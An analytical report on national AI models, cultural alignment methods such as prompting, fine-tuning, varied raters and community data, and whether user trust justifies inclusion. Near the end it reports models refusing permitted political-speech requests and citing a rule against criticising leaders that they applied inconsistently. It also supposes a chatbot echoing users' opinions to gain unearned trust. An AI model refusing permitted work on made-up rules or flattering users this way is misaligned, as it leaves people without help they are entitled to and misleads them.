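Governments and companies have begun to build national models, which serve a country's or region's own languages and institutions. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that promotes open-source software, counted more than 40 national or sector-specific projects announced in the 18 months before its 2025 report. Another of its publications, *How to Achieve Independence, Privacy, and Trust in the Adoption of AI*, lists three usual motives. One is cultural, to build local rules, norms and languages into the model. The other two are to keep data secure and to depend less on foreign corporations.

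SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released the first in 2023. For later versions, it took open models from foreign companies, including Google and Alibaba, and trained them further on text from the region. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, but the new models probably keep some of the original models' cultural defaults.

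Jais, an Arabic model from the United Arab Emirates, also dates from 2023. Its developers trained the first version on about 72 billion tokens of Arabic and 279 billion tokens of English and code, because they could not find enough Arabic text for a model of that size. Arabic made up about a fifth of the training data, a far larger share than in an ordinary web crawl.

India's government chose the company Sarvam in 2025 to build a national model. Sarvam's models need fewer tokens for Indian languages, so users may get faster answers at lower prices, even if the models contain no more information about users' lives.

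National models also compete with global ones that keep improving. The best commercial models already do so well on the everyday questions in *Global PIQA* that a local model could score only slightly higher on that kind of test. A local model could still do better on regional law, informal speech or manners, where global models have more obvious gaps.

Usage figures are an especially poor guide to trust in national models. A bank or ministry can build SEA-LION into its own service under another name, and users may never learn which model the service runs on.

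### Whether people trust local AI more

The closest evidence on trust in locally made systems comes from China, where people can compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 Chinese users. Those who trusted institutions more felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among users who trusted institutions less.

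This suggests that a local model's reputation depends partly on the institutions around it. A government that its citizens distrust might therefore gain little by putting its name on a chatbot. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, though people may trust a government to regulate AI without trusting it to build AI systems.

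Some people interviewed in China felt safer with Chinese AI tools because they believed their data would stay in the country, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*. This reason for preferring local AI is unrelated to how well the answers suit them. A foreign company could address the concern by storing data locally, if people believed that it did.

A preference for local AI may also have little effect on what people accept from a chatbot. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's perceived national origin did not affect how persuasive it was. Users may have doubted a foreign model's goodwill but still considered it a capable tool. People who trusted the AI's functioning moved towards its position, while those who trusted it as they might trust a person moved away.

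The study offers a hypothesis to explain this odd result. A user who thinks a foreign AI is sincere and principled may assume it is sincerely loyal to its makers' values rather than hers.

None of these studies compared trust in SEA-LION, Jais or Sarvam with trust in a foreign model. The comparison of DeepSeek and ChatGPT can't separate the effect of a local maker from the effect of local knowledge, because the two products differ in both. DeepSeek's default answers to questions about values have tended to be closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's, so cultural fit is not an obvious explanation for its advantage.

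Researchers could separate the effect of a local company name from that of local knowledge by showing Indonesians answers with or without accurate local detail, attributed at random to an Indonesian or an American company. Suppose trust in generic answers averages 4.0 out of 7 under the American name and 4.6 under the Indonesian one, while adding local detail under the American name raises it only to 4.2. The Indonesian name would then increase trust three times as much as the local detail. A company could get most of the increase in trust by putting an Indonesian name on a foreign model, without improving its answers.

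## Methods for making a model more culturally inclusive

Developers can change a model's instructions, train it further on cultural examples or on the judgements of a more varied group of raters, or collect new data with the people they want to serve. Whichever method they use, developers who want a chatbot to suit Singapore, for example, have to decide which Singaporeans it should suit, in which situations, and what would count as evidence of those people's values.

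### Choosing a target

Yao and colleagues examined these choices using Re3Culture, their October 2026 dataset on values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It has more than 700 participants, with at least 150 from each country. The recruitment website Prolific had only dozens of people in China and Singapore, so the team hired local firms. These firms screened candidates by nationality, ethnicity, main language, length of residence, family background and the culture they said they belonged to. They then gave priority to ages, regions and ethnic groups that still had too few participants. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some older and poorer people.

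Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about their values. They also picked realistic questions from a pool, ranked the values that mattered for each one, and wrote an answer. They did all this both from their own point of view and from the one they thought their community would expect.

The questionnaires predicted participants' rankings poorly. One of them scores ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction (choosing one's own path). If a woman in Seoul scores conformity above self-direction, the questionnaire would suggest that she ranks them in that order when deciding whether to leave a secure job. It predicted the order of such pairs correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had matched participants' own words to the ten values, and any errors in that matching would push the result towards 50%. But participants' priorities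 also changed with the subject. On average, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and rights, and much less on questions about personal life choices.

Many developers use international value surveys as their target, but a model could match a country's survey answers and still give its people advice they disagree with.

Yao and colleagues also asked language models to answer as members of each community, with a given age, gender and background. The simulated answers varied less than those of real participants. They were closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and in Singapore they were closer to those of Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. They also reflected what participants thought their community expected more closely than what participants themselves valued. Simulated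 respondents are much cheaper than real ones, but a developer who relied on them would mostly learn what people in a country think is expected of them.

A national sample can also hide large differences between demographic groups. By the team's measure, groups within a country differed almost as much (0.31) as countries differed from each other (0.35).

The dataset is itself biased because a language model helped choose the questions. The team kept only questions that models answered differently when role-playing people from different cultures. If Koreans and Japanese people answer a question differently but no model has learned that difference, the team would have discarded the question before any participant saw it.

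### Cultural prompting

The cheapest method is cultural prompting, or telling a model which country to answer for. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, used this instruction, with the name of a country filled in:

> From now on, respond as someone from Japan would.

A developer can put such a sentence in the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This method works on any model, including one the developer cannot retrain.

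Luther and Brown tried cultural prompting on the eight models whose defaults they had measured with Hofstede's survey. Seven moved closer overall to the countries named in the prompts, but Llama 3.1 moved further away in five of six cases. The table shows the summed distance of all eight models from each country's human scores.

| Country named | Change in distance | Rank afterwards (1 = closest) |
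|---|---|---|
| India | −22% | 2 |
| Japan | −19% | 4 |
| China | −17% | 5 |
| United States | −13% | 1 |
| Iran | +4% | 3 |
| France | +14% | 6 |

Prompting narrowed the gap between the models' answers and a country's scores more for Japan and China than for the United States, but those two gaps were much larger to begin with. Even with prompting, no model came within 15 points per dimension of China. Japanese people score very high on what Hofstede called masculinity, a stress on competition and achievement, yet the models kept scoring low when told to answer as Japanese. Every model told to answer as French ended up closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. Perhaps the models had learned about France largely from what Americans write about it, though the experiment can't show this.

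The wording of the prompt matters too. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several versions on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They covered 13 countries in seven languages. For each question, they measured how far the model's answer was from the population's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

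gain = distance without a prompt − distance with the prompt

Suppose 80% of Egyptians answer yes to a question and 20% answer no. A model that answers no is 0.8 away from them, and a model that answers yes is 0.2 away. A prompt that changes the model's answer from no to yes therefore gains 0.6. The table shows the average gain for each wording.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
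|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking for a forecast worked better than asking the model to adopt a persona, while the two methods worked equally well for Claude. For GPT-5.4, forecasting removed about a fifth of the original distance. Some distance had to remain because the model gave one answer per question and people disagree. In the Egyptian example, no single answer can reduce the distance below 0.2.

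Forecasting helped most with religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and least with trust in institutions and views of democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese people report. Forecasting improved its answers little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where its default answers were already fairly close to people's own. The models seem to capture the broad outline of a country's values but few of the details. Local models did no better. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked a small version of the Arabic model Jais for forecasts, its answers moved slightly further from those of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

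For a chatbot, the most relevant row is probably "I am from [country]", since a real user might say that. That statement had little effect on three of the four models. Forecasting survey answers well is also different from giving good advice. A user in Amman who asks whether to lend her brother money doesn't want to hear how a typical Jordanian would answer a survey. A developer could have the model make a forecast first and then use it as background for its advice, but these experiments didn't test that.

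Prompting also requires the developer to know which country to name. An Indonesian student in Munich who writes in English gives few clues about her background, and her IP address suggests that she is German.

### Training on cultural examples

Developers who can retrain a model often use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. Each example paired a description of a person, including their country, age, sex and education, with that person's answers.

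The researchers then tested the models on different people from the same countries. For questions with ordered answers, they scored the similarity of two answers as

similarity = 1 − (steps between the answers ÷ the largest possible number of steps)

Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it is imitating. For example, on a question with four options, answers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Diversity measures how much the model's answers differ when it imitates people from different countries. Both alignment and diversity range from 0 to 100.

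Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but it also made the answers less diverse. Real people scored 37.9 for diversity, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave nearly everyone the same answers, wherever they came from.

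Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces many cultures to a narrow set of patterns inside the model, and they found some evidence for this in the activity of its artificial neurons. But the way they scored alignment could produce much of the effect by itself. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile answer yes. A model that always says yes matches 60% of them, while a model that says yes 60% of the time, as the group does, matches 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model can therefore score higher by ignoring the minority's answer.

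Fine-tuning did better in other tests. *AlignCultura* (2026) reports that two culturally fine-tuned models, CultureLLM and CulturePark, stereotyped people less than models with general-purpose alignment training did. Both results can be true, because a model can avoid crude remarks about Moroccans and still assume that they all hold the same opinion. *AlignCultura* also concludes that its best methods don't fully capture disagreement within a culture.

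It is also hard to predict which examples will help. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes fine-tuning three families of models on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data. No single property of the text predicted success, and the best choice depended on both the language and the model.

Some researchers would rather add more cultural content to ordinary post-training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere's research lab (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data by whether they contained cultural content. About 65% of a large web collection for pre-training contained it, compared with 12% of a popular set of example instructions and less than 1% of a set for teaching step-by-step reasoning. The team found that training models on data with these labels attached improved their scores on cultural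 tests.

The actual drop is probably smaller than these figures. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a dish. They also sampled an equal number of documents from every language except English, which gave small languages far more weight than they have on the web. The explanation is still convincing, because recent post-training concentrates on mathematics and code, where culture rarely comes up.

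### Learning from more varied raters

Post-training also depends on raters who compare a model's answers, and developers can recruit them from more places. It is hard to check how far developers do this because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

PRISM, an early public attempt at variety, is a dataset of 8,011 conversations with participants from many countries, but mostly from the West. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, PRISM included only nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. Community Alignment, a much larger dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India.

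Varied raters make little difference if all the answers they see are alike. A model asked four times about an interfering mother-in-law may recommend a frank talk every time. A rater in Jaipur who would ask an older relative to speak to the mother-in-law can't express that preference by choosing among the four. The Community Alignment study compared ordinary sets of answers with sets made more varied. Models trained on choices among ordinary answers barely moved from their default behaviour. Training on the varied sets raised win rates (how often the new answers beat the alternatives) for some kinds of values without lowering them for the others tested. This result doesn't rule out losses in other skills, such as mathematics.

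Raters' choices also reflect their values imprecisely. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for their preferences in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. A rater may pick an answer whose values she dislikes because it is clearer. The rating format also limits what a developer can learn. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's raters scored each answer from 1 to 100, but Community Alignment's only picked the best of four, so how they would have ranked the other three is unknown.

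More ratings don't guarantee a better result. For India, *PLURAL* had about 18,000 training examples and Community Alignment about 54,000, yet the models trained on *PLURAL* did better in that paper's tests. Yao and colleagues group *PLURAL* with datasets in which language models write answers to fit given profiles of values. Such examples show the intended values more clearly than a rater's click and are much cheaper, but they may repeat stereotypes the language model has learned.

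Even with good ratings, a single reward model favours the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead. If 70% of raters prefer the frank talk and 30% the older relative, then seven out of ten reward models should score the talk higher and three the relative. The developer can train a different version of the chatbot on each reward model. The method works without information about who the raters were, so nobody has to decide what "Indians" want. It leaves open which version a particular user should get.

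### Collecting data with communities

These methods add little local knowledge unless someone has recorded it in a form that a model can learn from. Groups around the world are trying to create such records by working directly with speakers. In 2020, Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages with help from speakers who had no formal training in the field.

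A group collecting recordings of Hausa speakers asking about crop diseases would begin by recruiting people from different regions, ages and trades, since farmers in Kano and in Niger may name the same pest differently. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Google has been funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, partly to capture this kind of dialect variation.

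A group that records people for training data needs their consent first. Participants should know who will use their voices, whether companies may train commercial products on them, and how to withdraw. They should also know the deadline for withdrawing, because even after a recording is deleted, its influence on a trained model is hard to remove. Individual consent may not be enough for material such as ceremonial songs, which a whole community may regard as its own.

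Paying raters is another expense. Community Alignment paid its raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took one minute, wages alone would come to roughly $110,000 to $350,000. Re3Culture cost from $15 per participant-hour in China to $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, but those figures include the recruiting firms' charges, so participants received less.

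Other speakers of the language must check the recordings and transcripts. Community Alignment trained its raters, tested their attention and had people review their written explanations. In a language with several dialects, the choice of checkers also matters, because a checker who learned standard Hausa at school might "correct" a regional word that the project was meant to preserve.

The group must then choose a licence. An open licence lets a university in Maiduguri build a farming assistant without paying anyone, but it gives a foreign company the same right. A restrictive licence gives the community more control but may discourage the developers whose products its members already use. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, is meant to let communities set their own terms. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that the industry's "original sin" was to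 train on data scraped from the internet.

The last step is to reuse the data, which determines whether speakers of the language benefit. The computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga and her colleagues have spent three years building a collection of more than 100,000 sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English. According to Massey University's *AI speaks English*, Sri Lanka's government is considering a translation system and could build on this work.

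Community collection is slow, but it can produce enough text to improve a translation system or test a chatbot. That text is far too little to change a general model's cultural default through quantity alone. At 20 words per sentence, 100,000 sentences in each language come to about 2 million words per language, while a large model's pre-training data contains trillions of tokens.

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations promised to do this work on a larger scale. They include Masakhane, OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic, Google, the World Bank and Senegal's telecommunications ministry. Their target, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), is for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The Gates Foundation has warned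 that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's words for "my water has broken" as "I've thrown away water".

The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for data gathered with consent, open licences, shared tests and local ownership, so that value "flows back to participating communities". It doesn't specify how to reconcile open licences with local ownership when a community wants to keep some of its data private, or how well a tool must work in a language before that language's speakers count towards the 3.4 billion. Its backers planned to work out the coalition's governance over the following year, with a secretariat to track each member's promises. CODI (2026), a coalition for online language access that also signed, argues that the effort will matter only if the signatories follow through, and wants developers to test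 their systems on low-resource languages.

### The objection that these methods stereotype people

Any method that adapts a model to "Indians" or "Brazilians" risks treating each person as the average member of the group. For example, a chatbot that has learned more about Brazil may send a vegetarian Brazilian even more barbecue recipes.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, June 2026) shows how much such averages can hide. The researchers wrote scenes in which a custom conflicts with somebody's wishes. In one, a guest at a meal in India wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. They presented 63 of these scenes to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked what the participants themselves would do and what would be socially appropriate.

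Participants often gave different answers about what they would do and what they thought was proper. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to put a personal wish first than they thought proper, while Americans and South Africans tended to be less willing. Participants also agreed with each other least when judging scenes set in their own country, perhaps because locals know the exceptions to simple rules that outsiders apply. If so, an outside developer could easily mistake a disputed custom for a settled one.

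Borah and colleagues also gave scenes to language models. The models were more likely to favor the custom over the guest's wish when a scene took place in East Asia, South Asia or the Middle East than in a Western or Latin American country. The country was also the strongest influence on people's answers, so this pattern isn't necessarily prejudice. More seriously, the models were poor at identifying which scenes divide people. Even for the best model, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.24. Giving the models a participant's country, age and gender brought two of the six closer to how often people put the personal wish first, but made others slightly worse.

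Every scene forced a choice between the custom and the wish, and GPT-4o had written the wishes. In real life, the guest might avoid that choice by asking her host whether she may start.

A chatbot can also ask users about their customs and preferences. This helps when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether her family keeps a custom, but it soon becomes tiresome if the chatbot asks about religion before suggesting a lunch. Asking about a user's own preferences is also little help when she needs to know what other people expect. For example, a Brazilian who is about to meet her Indonesian in-laws can tell the chatbot what she would like to do, but she wants to know what they would think of it.

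For such questions, the chatbot can offer several views. It might explain that many families would expect her to bring a gift, that younger relatives may not care, and that her husband will know. This works well for decisions that allow time for thought, but less well for an email that needs a single version. A list of views can also mislead by giving a rare opinion the same space as a common one. Yao and colleagues note that datasets of defensible opinions often contain little evidence about which communities hold each opinion.

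A developer can also let the chatbot personalise its answers within limits. Yao and colleagues suggest using a person's culture as a first guess that the chatbot revises as it learns more, and that never overrides what the person says. Suppose 70% of people in a country would rather raise a family quarrel through a relative than directly. If the chatbot knows only a user's country, it should lean towards the relative. If she then writes a message that is three times as likely to come from someone who prefers directness, the odds that she prefers the relative fall from 70:30 to 70:90. That is a 44% chance, so the chatbot should now lean slightly towards directness.

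A model should adapt to its users only within limits, because people may want things that would harm them or others, and because some facts, such as the safe dose of a medicine, don't depend on anyone's customs. People also tend to trust a chatbot that shares their opinions. A chatbot that learned each user's opinions and repeated them would avoid national stereotypes, but it would gain trust it hadn't earned.

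These replies to the objection work better for individual conversations than for training. A chatbot can ask a user about her family, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on survey answers has already chosen whose answers to include. For training, the best safeguards are to sample widely within each country and to check that the model's answers still vary about as much as people's do.

### Cost, effect and trust

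The methods differ greatly in what they cost and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | Cost | Best evidence of an effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | One sentence per conversation | Seven of eight models moved closer to the named countries | Made results worse for France, and helps little on trust in institutions |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Low for small models; 20 people per country in one study | Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points | Diversity fell far below that of real people |
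| More varied raters | $28 to $90 an hour for thousands of people | Higher win rates when the candidate answers also varied | Ratings mix values with clarity and accuracy |
| Community data | Years of work by speakers and researchers | A large dataset for Sinhala, Tamil and English | Too small to change a general model's default |

None of these results measures users' trust. The evidence for prompting and fine-tuning comes from comparing models with surveys, and the evidence for using varied raters comes from seeing which answers won comparisons. Yao and colleagues surveyed users, but about whether they would be willing to use a better-fitting model.

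Inexpensive methods such as prompting and fine-tuning also rely mainly on information already in the model. A prompt can get a model to use what it learned in training about Indonesian weddings, and fine-tuning can make it do so more often, but neither will supply this year's prices for wedding halls in Surabaya. That kind of information has to come from people in Surabaya or from sources they keep up to date.

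## Whether trust is a good reason for inclusion

The main practical strength of the trust argument is that a company is more likely to pay for inclusion if it expects more people to trust and use its product as a result. Inclusion has continuing costs, such as paying people in Surabaya to keep a chatbot's wedding prices up to date. A manager who thinks the company owes Javanese speakers a good chatbot still has to persuade the finance department to cover those costs, and a forecast of new customers will usually be more persuasive than a moral principle.

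The argument also connects fairness with adoption, because a chatbot that treats Hausa speakers fairly doesn't help those who won't use it. If Natale and colleagues are right that inclusion and efficiency go together, a company can pursue both with the same work.

The argument is also attractive because it treats users' judgement as evidence of quality. Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which AI graders agreed poorly with people in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. If a new version of a chatbot gets worse in Odia, its automatic scores may not show it, and a drop in trust among Odia speakers could be the developer's first warning. How reliable this evidence is depends on how well users can judge the answers. Few parents can spot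 a wrong dose of paracetamol, though a couple in Surabaya will notice if a chatbot gives the wrong price for a wedding hall.

### Trust without better answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, and its users can't tell which answers are right. If they accept 60 of every 100 answers, they accept 42 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Now suppose the company gives the chatbot a local name, or tells users how diverse its data are, and users start to accept 80. The chatbot is no better, but its users now accept 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

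They have gained 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so they come out ahead as long as a wrong answer does less than 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for recipes, but it isn't for a baby's medicine doses.

The chatbot's accuracy would have to rise to 77.5% for users to accept 80 in 100 answers without accepting more wrong ones. Users can also benefit without accepting more answers. If they learned to tell right answers from wrong ones and accepted 56 right ones but only 4 wrong ones, they would still accept 60 in 100, and a company that tracked only acceptance would see no change.

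People do rely on confident mistakes, and how often they do so varies with the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first had three models answer thousands of exam questions and state how sure they were. They counted how often an answer with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", was wrong. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both their languages, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Multiplying the two results gives

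over-reliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

The table shows the figures for GPT-4o.

| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Over-reliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

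The risk was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. If people had relied on confident answers in Japanese only as often as they did in English, the risk in Japanese would have been 9.9%. A little over half of the gap therefore comes from the model making more mistakes in Japanese, and the rest from people relying on its confident answers more often.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, which fits how Japanese speakers themselves talk. But participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese, perhaps because phrases like "I think" are so common in Japanese that they signal little doubt. A developer who checked only whether the chatbot's wording sounded natural would have missed this problem.

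The percentages are rough. Participants saw only the beginning of each reply, so they couldn't spot mistakes, and the error rates come from a different set of questions. The models date from 2024, and all four languages have plenty of text available. Still, the result for Japanese is striking because few Japanese respondents in the Melbourne survey were willing to trust AI. Bilingual people who take paid studies online may not be typical, but low trust in a survey evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use AI cautiously.

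A defender of the trust argument can reply that too little trust also does damage. If acceptance fell from 60 answers to 40, users would miss 14 right answers while avoiding 6 wrong ones, and someone who lives hours from a doctor may have nothing better to go on. This is a good reply, but it changes the goal from more trust to trust that follows accuracy, and a company can't claim to have achieved that without measuring both trust and accuracy.

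### Groups with little trust to offer

Britons are much less willing than Nigerians to trust AI. A company that spent its money where trust had the most room to grow would therefore favour Britain, even though its chatbot probably handles Britain's main language best.

Small groups would do even worse. Suppose a project in a language with 50 million speakers would raise the share who trust a chatbot by 2 percentage points, while one in a language with 200,000 speakers would raise it by 50 points. The first project would lead a million more people to trust the chatbot, and the second 100,000. The company would choose the first, even though most speakers of the larger language would hardly notice a difference, while the second would make the chatbot usable in the smaller language for the first time.

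The trust argument can justify inclusion in some of these cases. High trust can fall, as it did in Brazil, so a company might improve its answers for Nigerians before its mistakes reduce their trust. Governments and foundations can also pay for work that earns no profit. But a foundation that funds work on a language with 200,000 speakers needs a reason other than the amount of trust the work will gain.

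One such reason is equal service. When a company offers a chatbot in Bengali, its Bengali users can reasonably expect about the same quality and protection as its English users. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and testing in several languages for only five.

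Judging models by their worst-served group instead of their average can change which one seems best. Yong and colleagues reanalysed a test that scored models out of 100 on avoiding harmful answers in each of ten languages. An early version of ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2), but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). The open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. These models are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But any developer who reports only an average could hide a similar failure.

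Equal service has limits as a principle. No company can serve 7,000 languages equally well, and one that served Bengali speakers badly could make service equal among its remaining users by withdrawing the Bengali version. The case for equal service is strongest when people can't go elsewhere, as when a ministry closes its counter and lets people apply for benefits only through a chatbot.

Linguistic rights are another reason for inclusion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, forbids states from denying linguistic minorities the use of their own language. The treaty protects people from interference more clearly than it entitles them to a chatbot in their language, and it binds governments rather than companies. It therefore supports a demand for public services in Quechua better than a demand that a Californian company add Quechua to its chatbot.

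Self-determination, a community's right to run its own affairs, goes further because it includes the right to refuse the technology. Shi and DiFranzo treat the governance of multilingual AI as a matter of rights, and they want communities to help hold developers to account. A community with that power might ask for better answers in its language, or tell the company to leave its language alone. A company aiming to increase trust would have little reason to offer the second choice.

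### Inclusion without control

A company can use a community's language, stories and labour in a product and still make every decision about that product itself. Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, describes how low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make face-recognition data more varied. The data became more inclusive, but the people photographed had no say in how their images were used.

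Hoffmann argues that talk of inclusion makes such projects harder to oppose. When a critic objects to collecting images of people's faces, the company promises to collect them more inclusively, and the option of not collecting them is no longer discussed. The company wins praise, gains more detailed data to use in marketing or to sell, and gives regulators less reason to step in. It also keeps the power to decide which groups it will recognise and how.

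The article is a critical reading of selected statements by companies and researchers, so it can't show how often inclusion works this way. But it identifies a harm that a survey of trust would miss, because people can trust a product without knowing that its maker took their data.

Indigenous knowledge raises a further difficulty, since it often comes with rules about who may share it. Gattupalli, in *The Cultures That Calibrate AI* (2026), uses the example of a question about how a community governs its land. The people who rate a model's answers in post-training are likely to be pleased by a neat three-paragraph summary, but may find an answer evasive if it starts by establishing who in the community has the authority to speak on the subject. Gattupalli argues that a model trained on such knowledge without its rules distorts it, and that the community has no formal way to contest the result.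 The essay is short and has no data on how raters mark such answers, but its argument fits how post-training works.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance were published in 2019 in response to this problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Most projects that add a language to a commercial chatbot aim for something like collective benefit, but authority to control is much more demanding for a company because the community could then refuse.

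Community-owned projects are the best reply to Hoffmann, because they show that people can take part in AI on their own terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of the Māori language from its community, used them to build speech-recognition tools, and has kept control of the data. Natale and colleagues point to Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce data in their own languages. Fair pay addresses the complaint about labour, though a well-paid worker may still have no say in what a company builds with her recordings.

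Ownership doesn't settle who speaks for a community. Its members may disagree, and a council of elders can't easily give consent for young people who have moved to the city. One way to tell whether a community has real control is to look at what happens when it refuses. A community that withholds its ceremonial songs has control if the company leaves them alone, but not if the company copies them from a video site.

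### Local values and individual rights

A chatbot that fits the majority in a culture can fail people who disagree with that majority. Suppose a young man asks whether to tell his family that he is gay, in a country where most people condemn homosexuality. A chatbot that answered in line with the majority's view might gain trust across the country while giving him harmful advice.

Governments can also shape what looks like local opinion. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection matched media that the state had scripted or curated. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The team then trained Llama 2 further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government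 than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues gave nine people pairs of answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions. One answer came from a prompt in Chinese and the other from a prompt in English, but the nine were not told which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free, although this result is only a correlation.

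ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the team found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Governments that control the press may not need to try, because a developer who adds Chinese text to serve Chinese speakers better may also add the state's wording.

Some models also apply one country's speech restrictions to users in another. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. It sent the requests from an Australian internet address. The models refused 14% of requests about five places with few limits on political speech, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of those about five countries that restrict it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

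The Oversight Board found that models were inconsistent about which leaders they would criticise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five requested flyers against Turkey's president but none against Cambodia's king. Some models cited a rule against criticising any world leader when they refused, then criticised Donald Trump. The Board used only a small number of prompts and could not determine whether the cause was training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions.

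Caution about politics can help the user. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for the restrictive countries and 12% for the permissive ones. If a student asks for a protest flyer, a warning may help her in Bangkok, where she can go to prison for insulting the king, but she doesn't need one in Brisbane, which has no such law.

The best reply to this objection is that a culture also includes its dissidents, religious minorities and gay people, so a developer who copies the government's position or the majority view has included only part of it. Keeping an American default wouldn't avoid the problem either, because that default also reflects particular values. But developers still have to decide what to do when a law requires or a majority wants something that would harm somebody.

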